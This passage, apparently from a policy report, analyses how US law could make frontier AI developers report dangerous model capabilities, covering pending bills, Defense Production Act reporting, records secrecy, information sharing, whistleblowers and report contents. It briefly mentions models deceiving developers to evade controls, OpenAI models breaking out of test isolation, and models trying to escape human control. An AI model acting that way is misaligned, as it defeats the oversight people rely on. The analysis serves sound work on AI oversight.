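The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how the reporting might work. It would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive registrations and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists what would count as a "critical safety incident":

- someone steals a model's weights or gets access to them without permission;
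- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a designed evaluation and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The power-grid finding fits none of these, because a model that breaks into a simulated grid during a planned test has not harmed anyone or escaped. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Under Secretary would also have received developers' safety frameworks and transparency reports. Those might mention the finding, but perhaps too late or in too little detail for a utility to use.

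The outside checks might have missed it too. The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), defines an assessment as a review of whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring are adequate. An assessor could truthfully report that a company had excellent procedures without telling the regulator that its newest model could get into the grid.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models themselves, both before a company used them internally and before release. The earlier test matters because Anthropic had been using Mythos for six weeks by the time it announced the model, and OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during the company's own tests. An approval required only at release, as the MONITOR Act's seems to be, would have come too late to prevent that breakout. Even early testing carries some of the same risk,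 since the breakout happened during a test.

It is less clear who would hear about the results. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act covers safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency from developers, while Hashim and colleagues concentrate on testing, standards and blocking powers. Neither describes a duty to warn hospitals or utilities. Without one, the regulator could hold back a model for four months while utilities made no repairs because they hadn't been told of the danger. Any of the three bills could fix this fairly easily by requiring the regulator to send urgent findings to CISA or another lead agency.

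### What it could order, and when

Blocking a model is the most drastic of several powers in the bills. The SAFE AI Act would impose civil penalties for violations and give the government emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The July FRONTIER Act would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favourable analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation.

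The word "immediate" is hard to apply to a capability report. A model kept inside a laboratory isn't an immediate danger to anyone, however good it is at hacking, but it may become one within hours of going on sale. If lawyers read the word strictly, officials would have to wait to act until just before a launch, when a delay costs the company most and officials have the least time to check the evidence.

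The timetable of the SAFE AI Act makes this worse. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If the evaluators are among those measures, the government could block models for a year and a half before it had evaluators to tell it which ones to block. Over those 18 months, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become about 14 times as long, at the rate AISI estimated in February.

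The July FRONTIER Act gave the Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, including the minimum contents of a developer's safety framework and the terms for licensing verifiers. But the post on LessWrong notes that the bill created the office in a single line of its definitions section. The government would have had to appoint the Under Secretary, hire staff and finish the rules in six months. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts only seven weeks between the sponsors' 269-page discussion draft and the bill they introduced, but building an agency takes longer than drafting a bill.

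A poorly targeted order could also hurt defenders. A blanket suspension of Mythos would have stopped Anthropic's partners from using it to repair important software. It would be better to give the regulator the power to restrict who gets a model. A licensing law would need to specify whether giving a model to defenders counts as releasing it.

### What company leaders have asked for

OpenAI supported licensing around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI's more complicated June 2026 blueprint for federal law proposes a testing requirement that relies on the Commerce Department's testing centre, the use of private assessors, and liability for severe harm with no blanket safe harbour (a legal rule that would shield companies from liability).

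The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint, finds weaknesses in all three parts. The testing requirement would be effective only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The private assessors would have to start from scratch, and with only about five leading developers to examine, the government might do the job faster and more independently. The liability rule is meant to create consequences for breaching the other duties, but the blueprint states it as a single principle and leaves the difficult legal drafting to others. These criticisms are fair, and the second is also a good reason to prefer the SAFE AI Act's evaluators to the private verifiers in the other two bills.

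In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor, though he opposes a general pause.

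Anthropic's lobbying had looked rather different a month earlier, when Politico published a draft bill the company was circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. He also feared that passing it would delay stronger rules. Amodei may have changed his mind, or the company may have been asking for what it thought Congress would pass. Either way, a bill that a company circulates is better evidence than an essay of what the company will accept.

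### Whether punishment and information mix

Supporters of a voluntary exchange think, as the Frontier Model Forum does, that companies will share less with a body that can punish them. A developer that expects to lose months of sales over a frightening test result might describe the result vaguely or have its lawyers approve every sentence.

People who want a regulator answer that companies will tell a body without regulatory powers only what it suits them to share. The September letter to the Senate makes a version of this argument, which is also the main argument for mandatory reporting.

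Both sides are probably right, but about different information. The government can require companies to report a stolen model or the score on a specified test, and it can check whether they did, so penalties work reasonably well for those reports. It can't easily require an engineer to pass on a suspicion or describe a near miss that left no trace outside the company. Those reports depend on goodwill, and the threat of a fine will discourage some of them.

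A law could therefore require a short list of reports and protect whatever companies volunteer beyond it. The usual protection is a ban on using a voluntary report as evidence in enforcement. If a developer told the coordinator about a near miss, the regulator couldn't fine the company based on that report, though it could still act on the same facts if its own evaluators found them. The ban would have to exclude anything on the required list. Otherwise a company could gain immunity by "volunteering" a report it was already required to submit.

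A protected report could reveal a model that the government ought to stop. Officials could hardly ignore it, so the ban would presumably cover fines but not emergency orders. But a company with billions of dollars at stake in a launch would fear an order more than a fine, so protection from fines wouldn't reassure it much. Lawmakers could reduce this fear by requiring the regulator to try narrower restrictions first and by giving the company a quick appeal. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process, which might include such measures.

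Private lawsuits raise a similar problem. If developers are liable for harm their models cause to third parties, the people suing them could use a candid report as evidence. A ban that binds only the regulator wouldn't prevent that. But a company that kept quiet about a known danger might look even worse in court, so liability may also encourage developers to report.

Another way to reassure companies is to have one agency receive reports and another regulate. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the officer who received incident reports would also have written the rules. An outline from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn would instead send frontier developers' reports to the Department of Homeland Security, while a separate provision would have the Federal Trade Commission write rules on minimum safeguards. Hersman's firewall would likewise separate her fusion centre from regulators. Separation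 makes a promise of confidentiality easier to believe, but it can leave the regulator unaware of a danger that another part of the government knows about. The agency that receives reports would therefore need a narrow, published exception that lets it alert the regulator in the worst cases.

Depending less on what management chooses to say would also help. Blackburn's outline would let developers' employees report critical safety incidents anonymously. Evaluators inside a company could see test results for themselves. They would still need staff to tell them which results were surprising, and staff might write less down if they thought the evaluators were looking for violations. But a company would find it much harder to hide a dangerous model from people who were testing it.

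### The case against licensing

A regulator that is short of staff will let dangerous models through if it has to act to block them, and will delay safe ones if developers have to wait for a licence. Opponents of the MONITOR Act's approach worry about the delays, and the Institute for Security and Technology's doubts about the testing centre's capacity suggest that either problem could occur.

Opponents also fear that delays would help China. If the American lead is seven to eight months, as IAPS's playbook estimated, a 90-day wait for approval would use up well over a third of it, assuming Chinese work continued at the same speed. Unless the law also restricts work on the next model while officials examine the last one, developers can continue that work and the loss would be smaller. According to CSIS, the federal government had grown worried about chilling AI development and had opposed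 state efforts to regulate frontier models. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies.

The best reply is that American companies already face delays without knowing the rules, as Anthropic did when the government suspended its models. A law with published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal might slow companies less, or at least let them plan. But the law would need an actual deadline and a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it.

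David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can accommodate resident evaluators and a three-month wait more easily than a new competitor whose investors expect a launch soon.

But the charge doesn't fit all the facts. The July FRONTIER Act required outside assessments only for very large developers, so a small competitor wouldn't have needed them until it grew. The wait that Amodei proposed would first delay whichever company had the strongest model, which could easily be Anthropic. The company's leaked October draft also proposed lighter rules than Congress was already considering, an unlikely way to burden rivals with paperwork. That draft may have been a different kind of capture, in which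 a company writes weak rules for itself. If so, the remedy is a stronger bill and assessors whom the developers neither choose nor pay.

None of the three bills will easily become law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Obernolte, who led the July FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The July bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, but the revised one leaves stronger state laws in place, which may affect those talks. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

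## What legal authority the office would need

Congress may not pass any of the AI bills soon, so a coordinator may have to rely on existing law. It would need the power to demand reports, keep them confidential and pass them on. The government already has each of these powers to some extent, but under laws written for other purposes. Two of the most important of these laws were due to expire on 11 December 2026.

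The three powers can also conflict. A strict promise of secrecy makes it harder to warn a hospital, and a company that is forced to report can lose legal protections it would have had if it had reported voluntarily.

### What a president can do alone

A president can tell federal agencies how to use the powers they already have. With an executive order, the president could open the office inside an existing department, invite companies to report, and tell officials how to handle the reports. Kraprayoon and colleagues point out that a president could also choose which agencies lead the working groups.

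An executive order can't impose a duty on private companies unless a statute already allows it. It also can't change public-records or antitrust law, stop one company from suing another, or provide money that Congress hasn't approved.

Section 3 of the 2026 order is supposed to protect the secrets and intellectual property of developers that let the government examine a model. But under section 5(c) of the White House text, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If an official leaked details of a model, the developer couldn't sue for breach of the order and would need to rely on a signed agreement or a statute.

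### How the 2023 order compelled reports

The 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law best known for letting the government move its orders to the front of a factory's queue. Section 705 of the Act allows the president to obtain information from any person as needed for "the enforcement or the administration of" the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, a negligible sum for a frontier developer, or imprisoned for up to a year, which its executives would take more seriously.

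The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally uses section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence, and companies must answer, according to its guidance. BIS still uses this power. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on what was holding back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing.

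The 2023 order used the same power for something closer to supervision. Section 4.2(a) required companies developing dual-use foundation models to report "on an ongoing basis" their training plans, who held the model's weights, how those weights were protected, and safety test results. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

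Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done for certain dangers, including biological weapons and the exploitation of software flaws. The reporting clause did not itself require those tests.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed amending its rules for industrial surveys to put the reports on a regular schedule. Companies would have reported every quarter and answered follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The reports would have covered plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

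Quarterly reporting works for tracking an industry but is too slow for urgent warnings. A developer that found a dangerous capability the day after filing could have waited almost three months to report it, unless BIS asked sooner. In the power-grid example, a three-month delay was enough to make the warning useless.

### Why lawyers doubted the legal basis

Section 705 exists to help the president carry out the Defense Production Act. An official who wants more ammunition made needs to know which factories produce explosives, so Section 705 clearly covers a survey of those factories. A test of whether a model can help someone grow a virus has a less obvious connection to administering a law about industrial production. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours free markets, criticised the use of a Cold War-era defence law for AI reporting.

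A permanent reporting duty also looks like regulation, which Congress usually authorises more explicitly. Courts have become less willing to find such powers in old, broadly worded statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for agency actions of great economic and political significance. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned in June 2024 that courts might strike down the reporting requirement. Two days after their memo appeared, the Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

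The government had a reasonable reply, because Section 705 expressly mentions reports and regulations and lets the president judge what information is needed. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a model that can break into a power grid is plainly relevant, though it is less clear whether a model that deceives its developer is.

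No court settled the question before Trump rescinded the order. A limited request for findings about attacks on infrastructure would probably have survived a challenge, but a permanent duty to report every kind of dangerous capability would have been much more vulnerable.

### What is left of the reporting power

The rescission in January 2025 ended the instruction to collect the reports, and BIS never finalised its proposed regulation. Section 705 didn't change, so a president could order similar reports again while the Act is in force. The 2026 order's disclaimer of licensing wouldn't prevent this, because a reporting requirement is not a licensing requirement.

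But the Act keeps expiring. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, then extended it to 30 September. A stopgap law that Trump signed in September moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

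The power to demand information might outlast the Act, because section 705 extends it for two years after the Act ends. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) does not list section 705 among the provisions exempt from expiry. A company that didn't want to report could ask a court to resolve the contradiction.

A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill to extend the Act to 2031. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information to $100,000 and bar the president from using the power to obtain sensitive personal information. The second change would help reassure AI companies' customers that a report wouldn't include their private conversations. By August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

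Even a renewed Act would be an unreliable basis for the office, since the next president could stop asking for reports. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* also notes that some people see the Act as a way to "nationalize" industry, so invoking it could make companies less willing to volunteer more than it requires.

The 2023 order also used emergency economic powers to have Commerce propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Those powers depend on a foreign interest in the transaction, so they would be little use for getting American developers to report on their own models.

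### Keeping reports out of public records

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. A rival company could ask for a developer's capability report, and so could a hostile government working through an intermediary.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. When a company had been required to submit information, courts used to ask, in most cases, whether releasing it would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court didn't decide whether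 the promise is required, so the coordinator should give one in writing.

A developer's unpublished test results would probably qualify. Three other kinds of information are less secure:

- results from the government's own tests, since the government didn't obtain them from someone else, although parts that reveal a company's secrets may still qualify;
- a report from an academic or other independent researcher, which may not be commercial information;
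- anything the developer has already published, for example in a system card.

The agency must also have good reason to think that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Other exemptions cover classified material and information that another statute requires the government to withhold. A short statute making every capability report secret by default would be more reliable than having officials argue over each one.

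If a company asks for confidentiality, the government can't publish information compelled under section 705 unless the president finds that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. This is close to what a coordinator needs, because it protects the company while allowing an urgent warning.

### When secrecy law blocks a warning

Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold a company's secrets, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal them without legal authority. The penalty includes up to a year in prison and mandatory removal from the job. This should reassure developers, although under *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) a company can't sue to enforce the Act directly. It can, however, ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its information unlawfully.

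The same law could stop the coordinator from doing its job. Suppose a developer reports that its model can break into the power grid and explains the method, which the developer regards as a trade secret. An official who sent the full report to a utility or a rival developer might be committing a crime. *Chrysler* also established that an agency can't authorize such disclosures by regulation unless Congress has given it the power to make that kind of rule.

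The easiest way to share a developer's confidential information is with its consent. The reporting form could ask the developer to agree in advance that the coordinator may share certain details with specified types of defenders. Officials could also leave the secret out of the warning, as intelligence agencies do with tear-line summaries. But a developer could refuse consent, and sometimes a defender needs the secret method itself. For those cases, Congress could let the coordinator share what is necessary in an emergency, with limits on what the recipient may do with it.

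### The 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest to a complete set of protections. It covers companies that share "cyber threat indicators", meaning information that describes or identifies a cyber threat, or defensive measures against one. If a company follows the Act's rules, including the removal of irrelevant personal information, it gets four main benefits:

- **Liability:** nobody can successfully sue it for sharing the information.
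- **Disclosure:** the information is exempt from federal and state public-records laws, and the company keeps its trade-secret rights.
- **Antitrust:** competitors may exchange the information for cybersecurity purposes, but not to fix prices or divide up markets.
- **Regulation:** agencies can't use the information to regulate or punish the company's lawful activities, though it may inform new rules on the security of information systems.

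The exemption from state public records law matters because some utilities and hospitals are public bodies. Without it, someone might be able to get a copy of a warning from a city-owned power company through a records request, even if the federal government had promised confidentiality.

The liability protection depends on where the company sends the information. To qualify, a report to the federal government generally has to go through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security. The president can designate another agency to run an additional process, but not the Defense Department or the NSA. A developer reporting a flaw to Gold Eagle, housed at the Treasury, should check which process it is using. A developer that tells the NSA about a model's hacking ability shouldn't assume the liability protection applies, though it may still get the other three protections.

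### Whether the 2015 Act is still in force

The 2015 Act was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. It first lapsed in autumn 2025, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse before the current extension. Congress had previously set expiry dates of 30 January and 30 September 2026.

Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reported that on 8 December the House introduced another stopgap, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the 2015 Act again. Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected after a lapse. But if a company makes a new finding during a lapse, its lawyers may reasonably tell it to wait before sharing it.

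Banks, utilities and other business groups are asking Congress for a much longer renewal that would extend the protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The Trump administration has also repeatedly called for a multi-year renewal. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, who insists on adding a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Democrats take over the committee next year, which may make a longer extension easier to pass.

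### Whether the 2015 Act covers a report about a model

Even if Congress made the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 permanent, it would cover only some reports of AI capabilities. If a model finds a flaw in a grid-control program, the flaw and the method the model used to exploit it are both clearly cyber threat indicators. A finding that the model is generally good at breaking into grid software is less clearly covered, because it may not identify any particular flaw or attack.

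The Act defines a security vulnerability to include any attribute of software that could help defeat a security control. The natural reading is that the vulnerability lies in the system under attack. A lawyer could still argue that the general finding qualifies, because an AI model is software and an ability to break into other systems is arguably such an attribute. But that reading would turn every good hacking tool into a vulnerability.

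A report that a model can help design a pathogen falls almost entirely outside the Act. So does a report that a model deceives its developer, unless the deception also threatens a computer system. A developer could add a few software flaws to a broader report, but that would protect the information about the flaws and perhaps nothing else. Congress could fix this by adding reports about dangerous AI capabilities to the definition, though it would first have to define those capabilities.

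The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which has no expiry date, may fill part of the gap. It protects information that someone voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security about the security of critical infrastructure. The information is exempt from public-records laws, and neither the government nor private parties can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the submitter's written consent. The department may use it to issue warnings if it hides the source and any proprietary details.

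The 2002 law fits the power-grid finding well, arguably better than the 2015 Act does. But it would protect the finding only if the developer sent it to Homeland Security voluntarily and asked for protection. If Congress made capability reports compulsory, it would need to write equivalent protection into the new law, or companies could end up with less protection than they have now.

### What a sharing agreement can promise

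Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested written agreements as a fallback. These are known as Information Sharing and Access Agreements, and Homeland Security has used them most. A developer and the coordinator might agree on who may see a report, how agencies must store it, and whether agencies may use it in an antitrust case. The developer and coordinator could also deal with the trade-secret problem by agreeing in advance which details may go to defenders.

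An agreement binds only those who sign it, so one between a developer and Commerce would not bind the Federal Trade Commission or a private company that wants to sue. An agency also can't contract out of the Freedom of Information Act, although its written promise of confidentiality helps protect the information from disclosure under Exemption 4. These agreements are a good way to start a voluntary system quickly, but a developer with a very alarming finding may want more protection than a contract provides.

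### Classified findings

The government can classify information only if it owns or controls the information or had it produced, so it can't classify a company's own test results just because they are frightening. It can classify its own assessment of those results, or the results of tests that a contractor ran for it.

The executive order that governs classification has an emergency exception. If there is an imminent threat to life, or if the defence of the homeland requires it, the head of an agency can authorise disclosure to someone who isn't otherwise eligible. The agency could then tell a hospital administrator about an attack under way. But the exception may not cover a capability that nobody has misused yet, so it does little to give defenders the months of notice they need.

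CISA already has authority to contact companies with ordinary cyber warnings. The 2026 order directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Those tools could help them respond to a warning, but this provision doesn't require anyone to send one.

### Closed meetings with companies

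A working group of agencies and companies could be subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Act covers groups that include outsiders and that the government sets up or uses to get collective advice. Such a group generally needs a charter, balanced membership and public notice of its meetings, which must be open unless an exception applies.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act shouldn't apply if CISA asks three developers separately what their models can do, because each is only supplying facts. It probably would apply if the developers and several utilities met regularly and jointly recommended how CISA should respond. CISA could close a discussion of trade secrets or classified material, but it would have to announce the meeting and justify closing it. The announcement alone might alert attackers to a problem.

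Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the homeland security secretary exempt a committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Kraprayoon and colleagues cite this as a reason to put the coordinator in CISA, since its working groups could meet privately and wouldn't need to include representatives from the whole industry. The 2023 executive order on AI used section 871 to set up an advisory board on AI safety and security.

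For years, the main group with this exemption was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where officials and infrastructure companies could talk privately. Homeland Security abolished it in March 2025 and by early 2026 was preparing a replacement called ANCHOR. Section 871 is still law, so the secretary can create a new council without Congress. The replacement would be useful to an AI coordinator only if it had the exemption and admitted AI developers, who aren't infrastructure operators in the usual sense.

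If the office were in ODNI, the director of national intelligence could exempt its committees from the rules when national security prevented them from complying. Commerce has no such general exemption, which is a disadvantage of putting the office there, as the 2024 memo proposed.

### Sharing between competitors

Antitrust law doesn't forbid competitors from discussing safety, and sharing a jailbreak so that they can all block it is unlikely to cause legal trouble. The risk rises if companies reveal launch dates or agree to hold back their models, since customers could argue that they had conspired to restrict supply. Private plaintiffs can seek triple damages, so even a weak case could worry a company's lawyers.

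The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects exchanges of cyber threat data but probably not a discussion of what a model can do in biology. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest that an independent coordinator might need a safe harbour from Congress or a no-action letter from the Federal Trade Commission, in which the agency's staff would say they did not plan to object. A letter would be quicker, but it wouldn't stop a private lawsuit.

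Another possibility is Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence. It gives those companies a defence against government and private antitrust cases. Activities under an approved agreement are also exempt from the advisory-committee rules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency made agreements with medical suppliers to coordinate information-sharing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

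Unlike section 705, section 708 doesn't expire with the rest of the Act, so it could be a better legal basis for a voluntary exchange than section 705 was for compulsory reports. Its drawback is that the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose, and officials have to supervise what the companies do. The government would need to set up the agreement before an emergency, because there would be little time during one.

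### Employees who report a danger

An employee who thinks their company is hiding a dangerous capability has little federal protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people reveal a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Training a model that is good at hacking may not break any law, so an employee who is right about the danger could still fall outside the Act's protection.

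Employees of federal contractors have more protection. The law bars their employers from punishing them for telling certain officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Several AI companies do government work, so some of their staff may qualify. But a worker would have to show that the law covered her employer, that she had told the right official and that the danger was specific enough. A warning that a model might help someone attack a power grid next year might be too vague.

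A statute for the office could protect anyone who reports a dangerous capability in good faith, whether or not the company has broken a law. It should also override non-disclosure agreements for reports to the office. It wouldn't need to protect someone who posts the details online.

### Testing for nuclear knowledge

Testing AI models for knowledge of nuclear weapons raises a separate legal problem. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret unless the government has declassified it. Many lawyers read this to include information that private people work out for themselves, and call such information "born secret". If a tester asks a model how to build a nuclear bomb and gets a correct answer, that answer may be secret under the Act as soon as the model produces it.

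The most serious criminal penalties generally apply only to someone who intends to harm the United States or has reason to believe the information will be used to harm it, so an honest tester is unlikely to go to prison. But she could still have a secret on an ordinary company computer, and emailing it to colleagues could make things worse. She also can't easily check whether the model's answer is correct, because an official who confirmed it would be revealing a secret too.

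The courts have never clearly settled how far the government can go in suppressing privately developed nuclear information. In 1979, a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb based largely on public sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

The safest arrangement is for the National Nuclear Security Administration to run the most sensitive tests, as it already does with Anthropic's models. Developers will still get worrying answers from their models by accident, and they need a secure way to report them. The Energy Department could publish instructions for handling and reporting these answers, and Congress could add a safe harbour for testers who follow the instructions.

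### Where the gaps are

A voluntary office could open under existing law if it had money and good agreements. The largest gaps in that law are in compulsory reporting and in protection for reports about dangers other than cyberattacks. The table lists each power the office would need.

| Power | Present legal basis | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Demand reports | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, due to expire on 11 December 2026 | A lasting statute that specifies who must report what, and how soon |
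| Keep reports out of public records | Exemption 4, section 705's confidentiality rule and the 2002 infrastructure law | An exemption for all capability reports, including the government's own test results |
| Shield companies from lawsuits and regulators | The 2015 Act, also due to expire on 11 December 2026 | A permanent law that covers dangers outside cybersecurity |
| Pass company secrets to defenders | The company's consent or a sharing agreement | Authority to share without consent in an emergency |
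| Share classified findings | Clearances, with an exception for emergencies | A clear rule for serious dangers that are not yet imminent |
| Meet companies in private | Section 871 for Homeland Security, and a separate exemption for ODNI | A standing council that includes AI developers |
| Let competitors share findings | The 2015 Act for cyber threats, and section 708 for approved agreements | An approved agreement or safe harbour for other capabilities |
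| Protect employees who report | Trade-secret immunity for reporting lawbreaking, and protections for contractors' staff | Protection when a model is dangerous but nobody has broken the law |
| Test for nuclear knowledge | Testing by the National Nuclear Security Administration | A safe harbour and instructions for company testers |

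## What should be reported, and how reports would be sorted

A law that requires reports has to name the companies it covers, list what they must send, and set a deadline. Those choices determine how many reports the coordinator receives and whether a small office could read them all.

### Which developers would have to report

Kraprayoon and colleagues would require reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 order. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a fragment of text) that the model trains on, so a model with a trillion parameters would exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

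A developer can work out this figure before training begins, and officials can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran. But compute has always been a rough guide to danger, and by 2026 it is a poor one. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 10^25 in 2026, well under the threshold. A company can also make a finished model more capable without adding to its training compute by using scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and check its own work. A small model trained on DNA could be dangerous far below 10^26 operations, which is why the 2023 order had a lower threshold for biology.

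Kraprayoon and colleagues expected the compute threshold to become outdated, so they wanted officials to be able to change it. Officials could lower it, perhaps to 10^25, if developers learned to get dangerous abilities from less compute, or raise it to 10^27 if society adapted or if models of that size proved harmless.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold but applies the rules only to developers that also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This limits the burden to a handful of rich companies, though it would miss a developer that reached a dangerous ability cheaply. In its May *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the group had advised the government to cover whole developers instead of single models, because a system's abilities come from the model, scaffolding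 and compute together. That approach would also cover inexpensive models from a covered company.

The alternative is to measure capability directly, as the NSA does for covered frontier models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds". Measuring capability is closer to what matters, but a developer could escape the rule by testing less, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed tests. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a threshold would burden relatively benign models.

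Using both kinds of threshold would probably work best. Compute or spending could determine who has to run the tests, and the results could determine what they have to report.

### What a report would contain

Kraprayoon and colleagues would have a developer's report include:

- the developer's name and address, and an identifier for the model;
- a marking that shows how sensitive the information is;
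- every dual-use capability test run during training and before release, with the results, the scale of the testing and who took part;
- current and planned safeguards, including plans for responding to an incident;
- the compute behind the model, including the chips, the training time, and where the computers are and who provides them.

Some of this would stay with the coordinator or the lead agency. A utility doesn't need the names of the testers, for example.

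The memo proposes that reports omit the model's architecture, training data, training techniques and fine-tuning techniques (methods for adjusting a model after its main training). This information is commercially valuable, and a thief could use it to build a competing model.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose giving the government most of the information the memo leaves out. Developers would describe the architecture, data and training methods of their current and upcoming models only to the government. Other developers and outside experts would receive information about risks and safeguards, but developers would have to contribute reports to receive any of it. Kolt and colleagues argue that officials can't judge a technology they don't understand, and note that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technologies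 thoroughly.

That is a good argument for a regulator that has to write rules, but a coordinator mainly needs to know what a model can do and who should hear about it. The memo's shorter list therefore suits a coordinator better. Fine-tuning is a partial exception. If a tester removed a model's safeguards with only an afternoon of fine-tuning, defenders should know how little effort it took, but they don't need the details of the method.

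The memo's list also omits when the developer plans to release the model, who can already use it, and how much skill the tester needed. An official trying to estimate lead time would want those details before the type and number of the chips.

### Capabilities, incidents and near misses

Moran's bill covers model capabilities as well as the incidents mentioned in its title. It would require a report within seven days if a developer knew or reasonably believed that a model could materially help someone attack critical infrastructure or build a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapon. The power-grid finding would clearly qualify. The same requirement would apply to stolen model weights, a model's attempts to escape human control, and near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

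Moran said the government needs this information "to act quickly", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). But the bill doesn't require anyone to warn those at risk, such as a utility. Commerce would have 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders about a report of imminent or continuing danger. It would be allowed, but not required, to share reports with other agencies.

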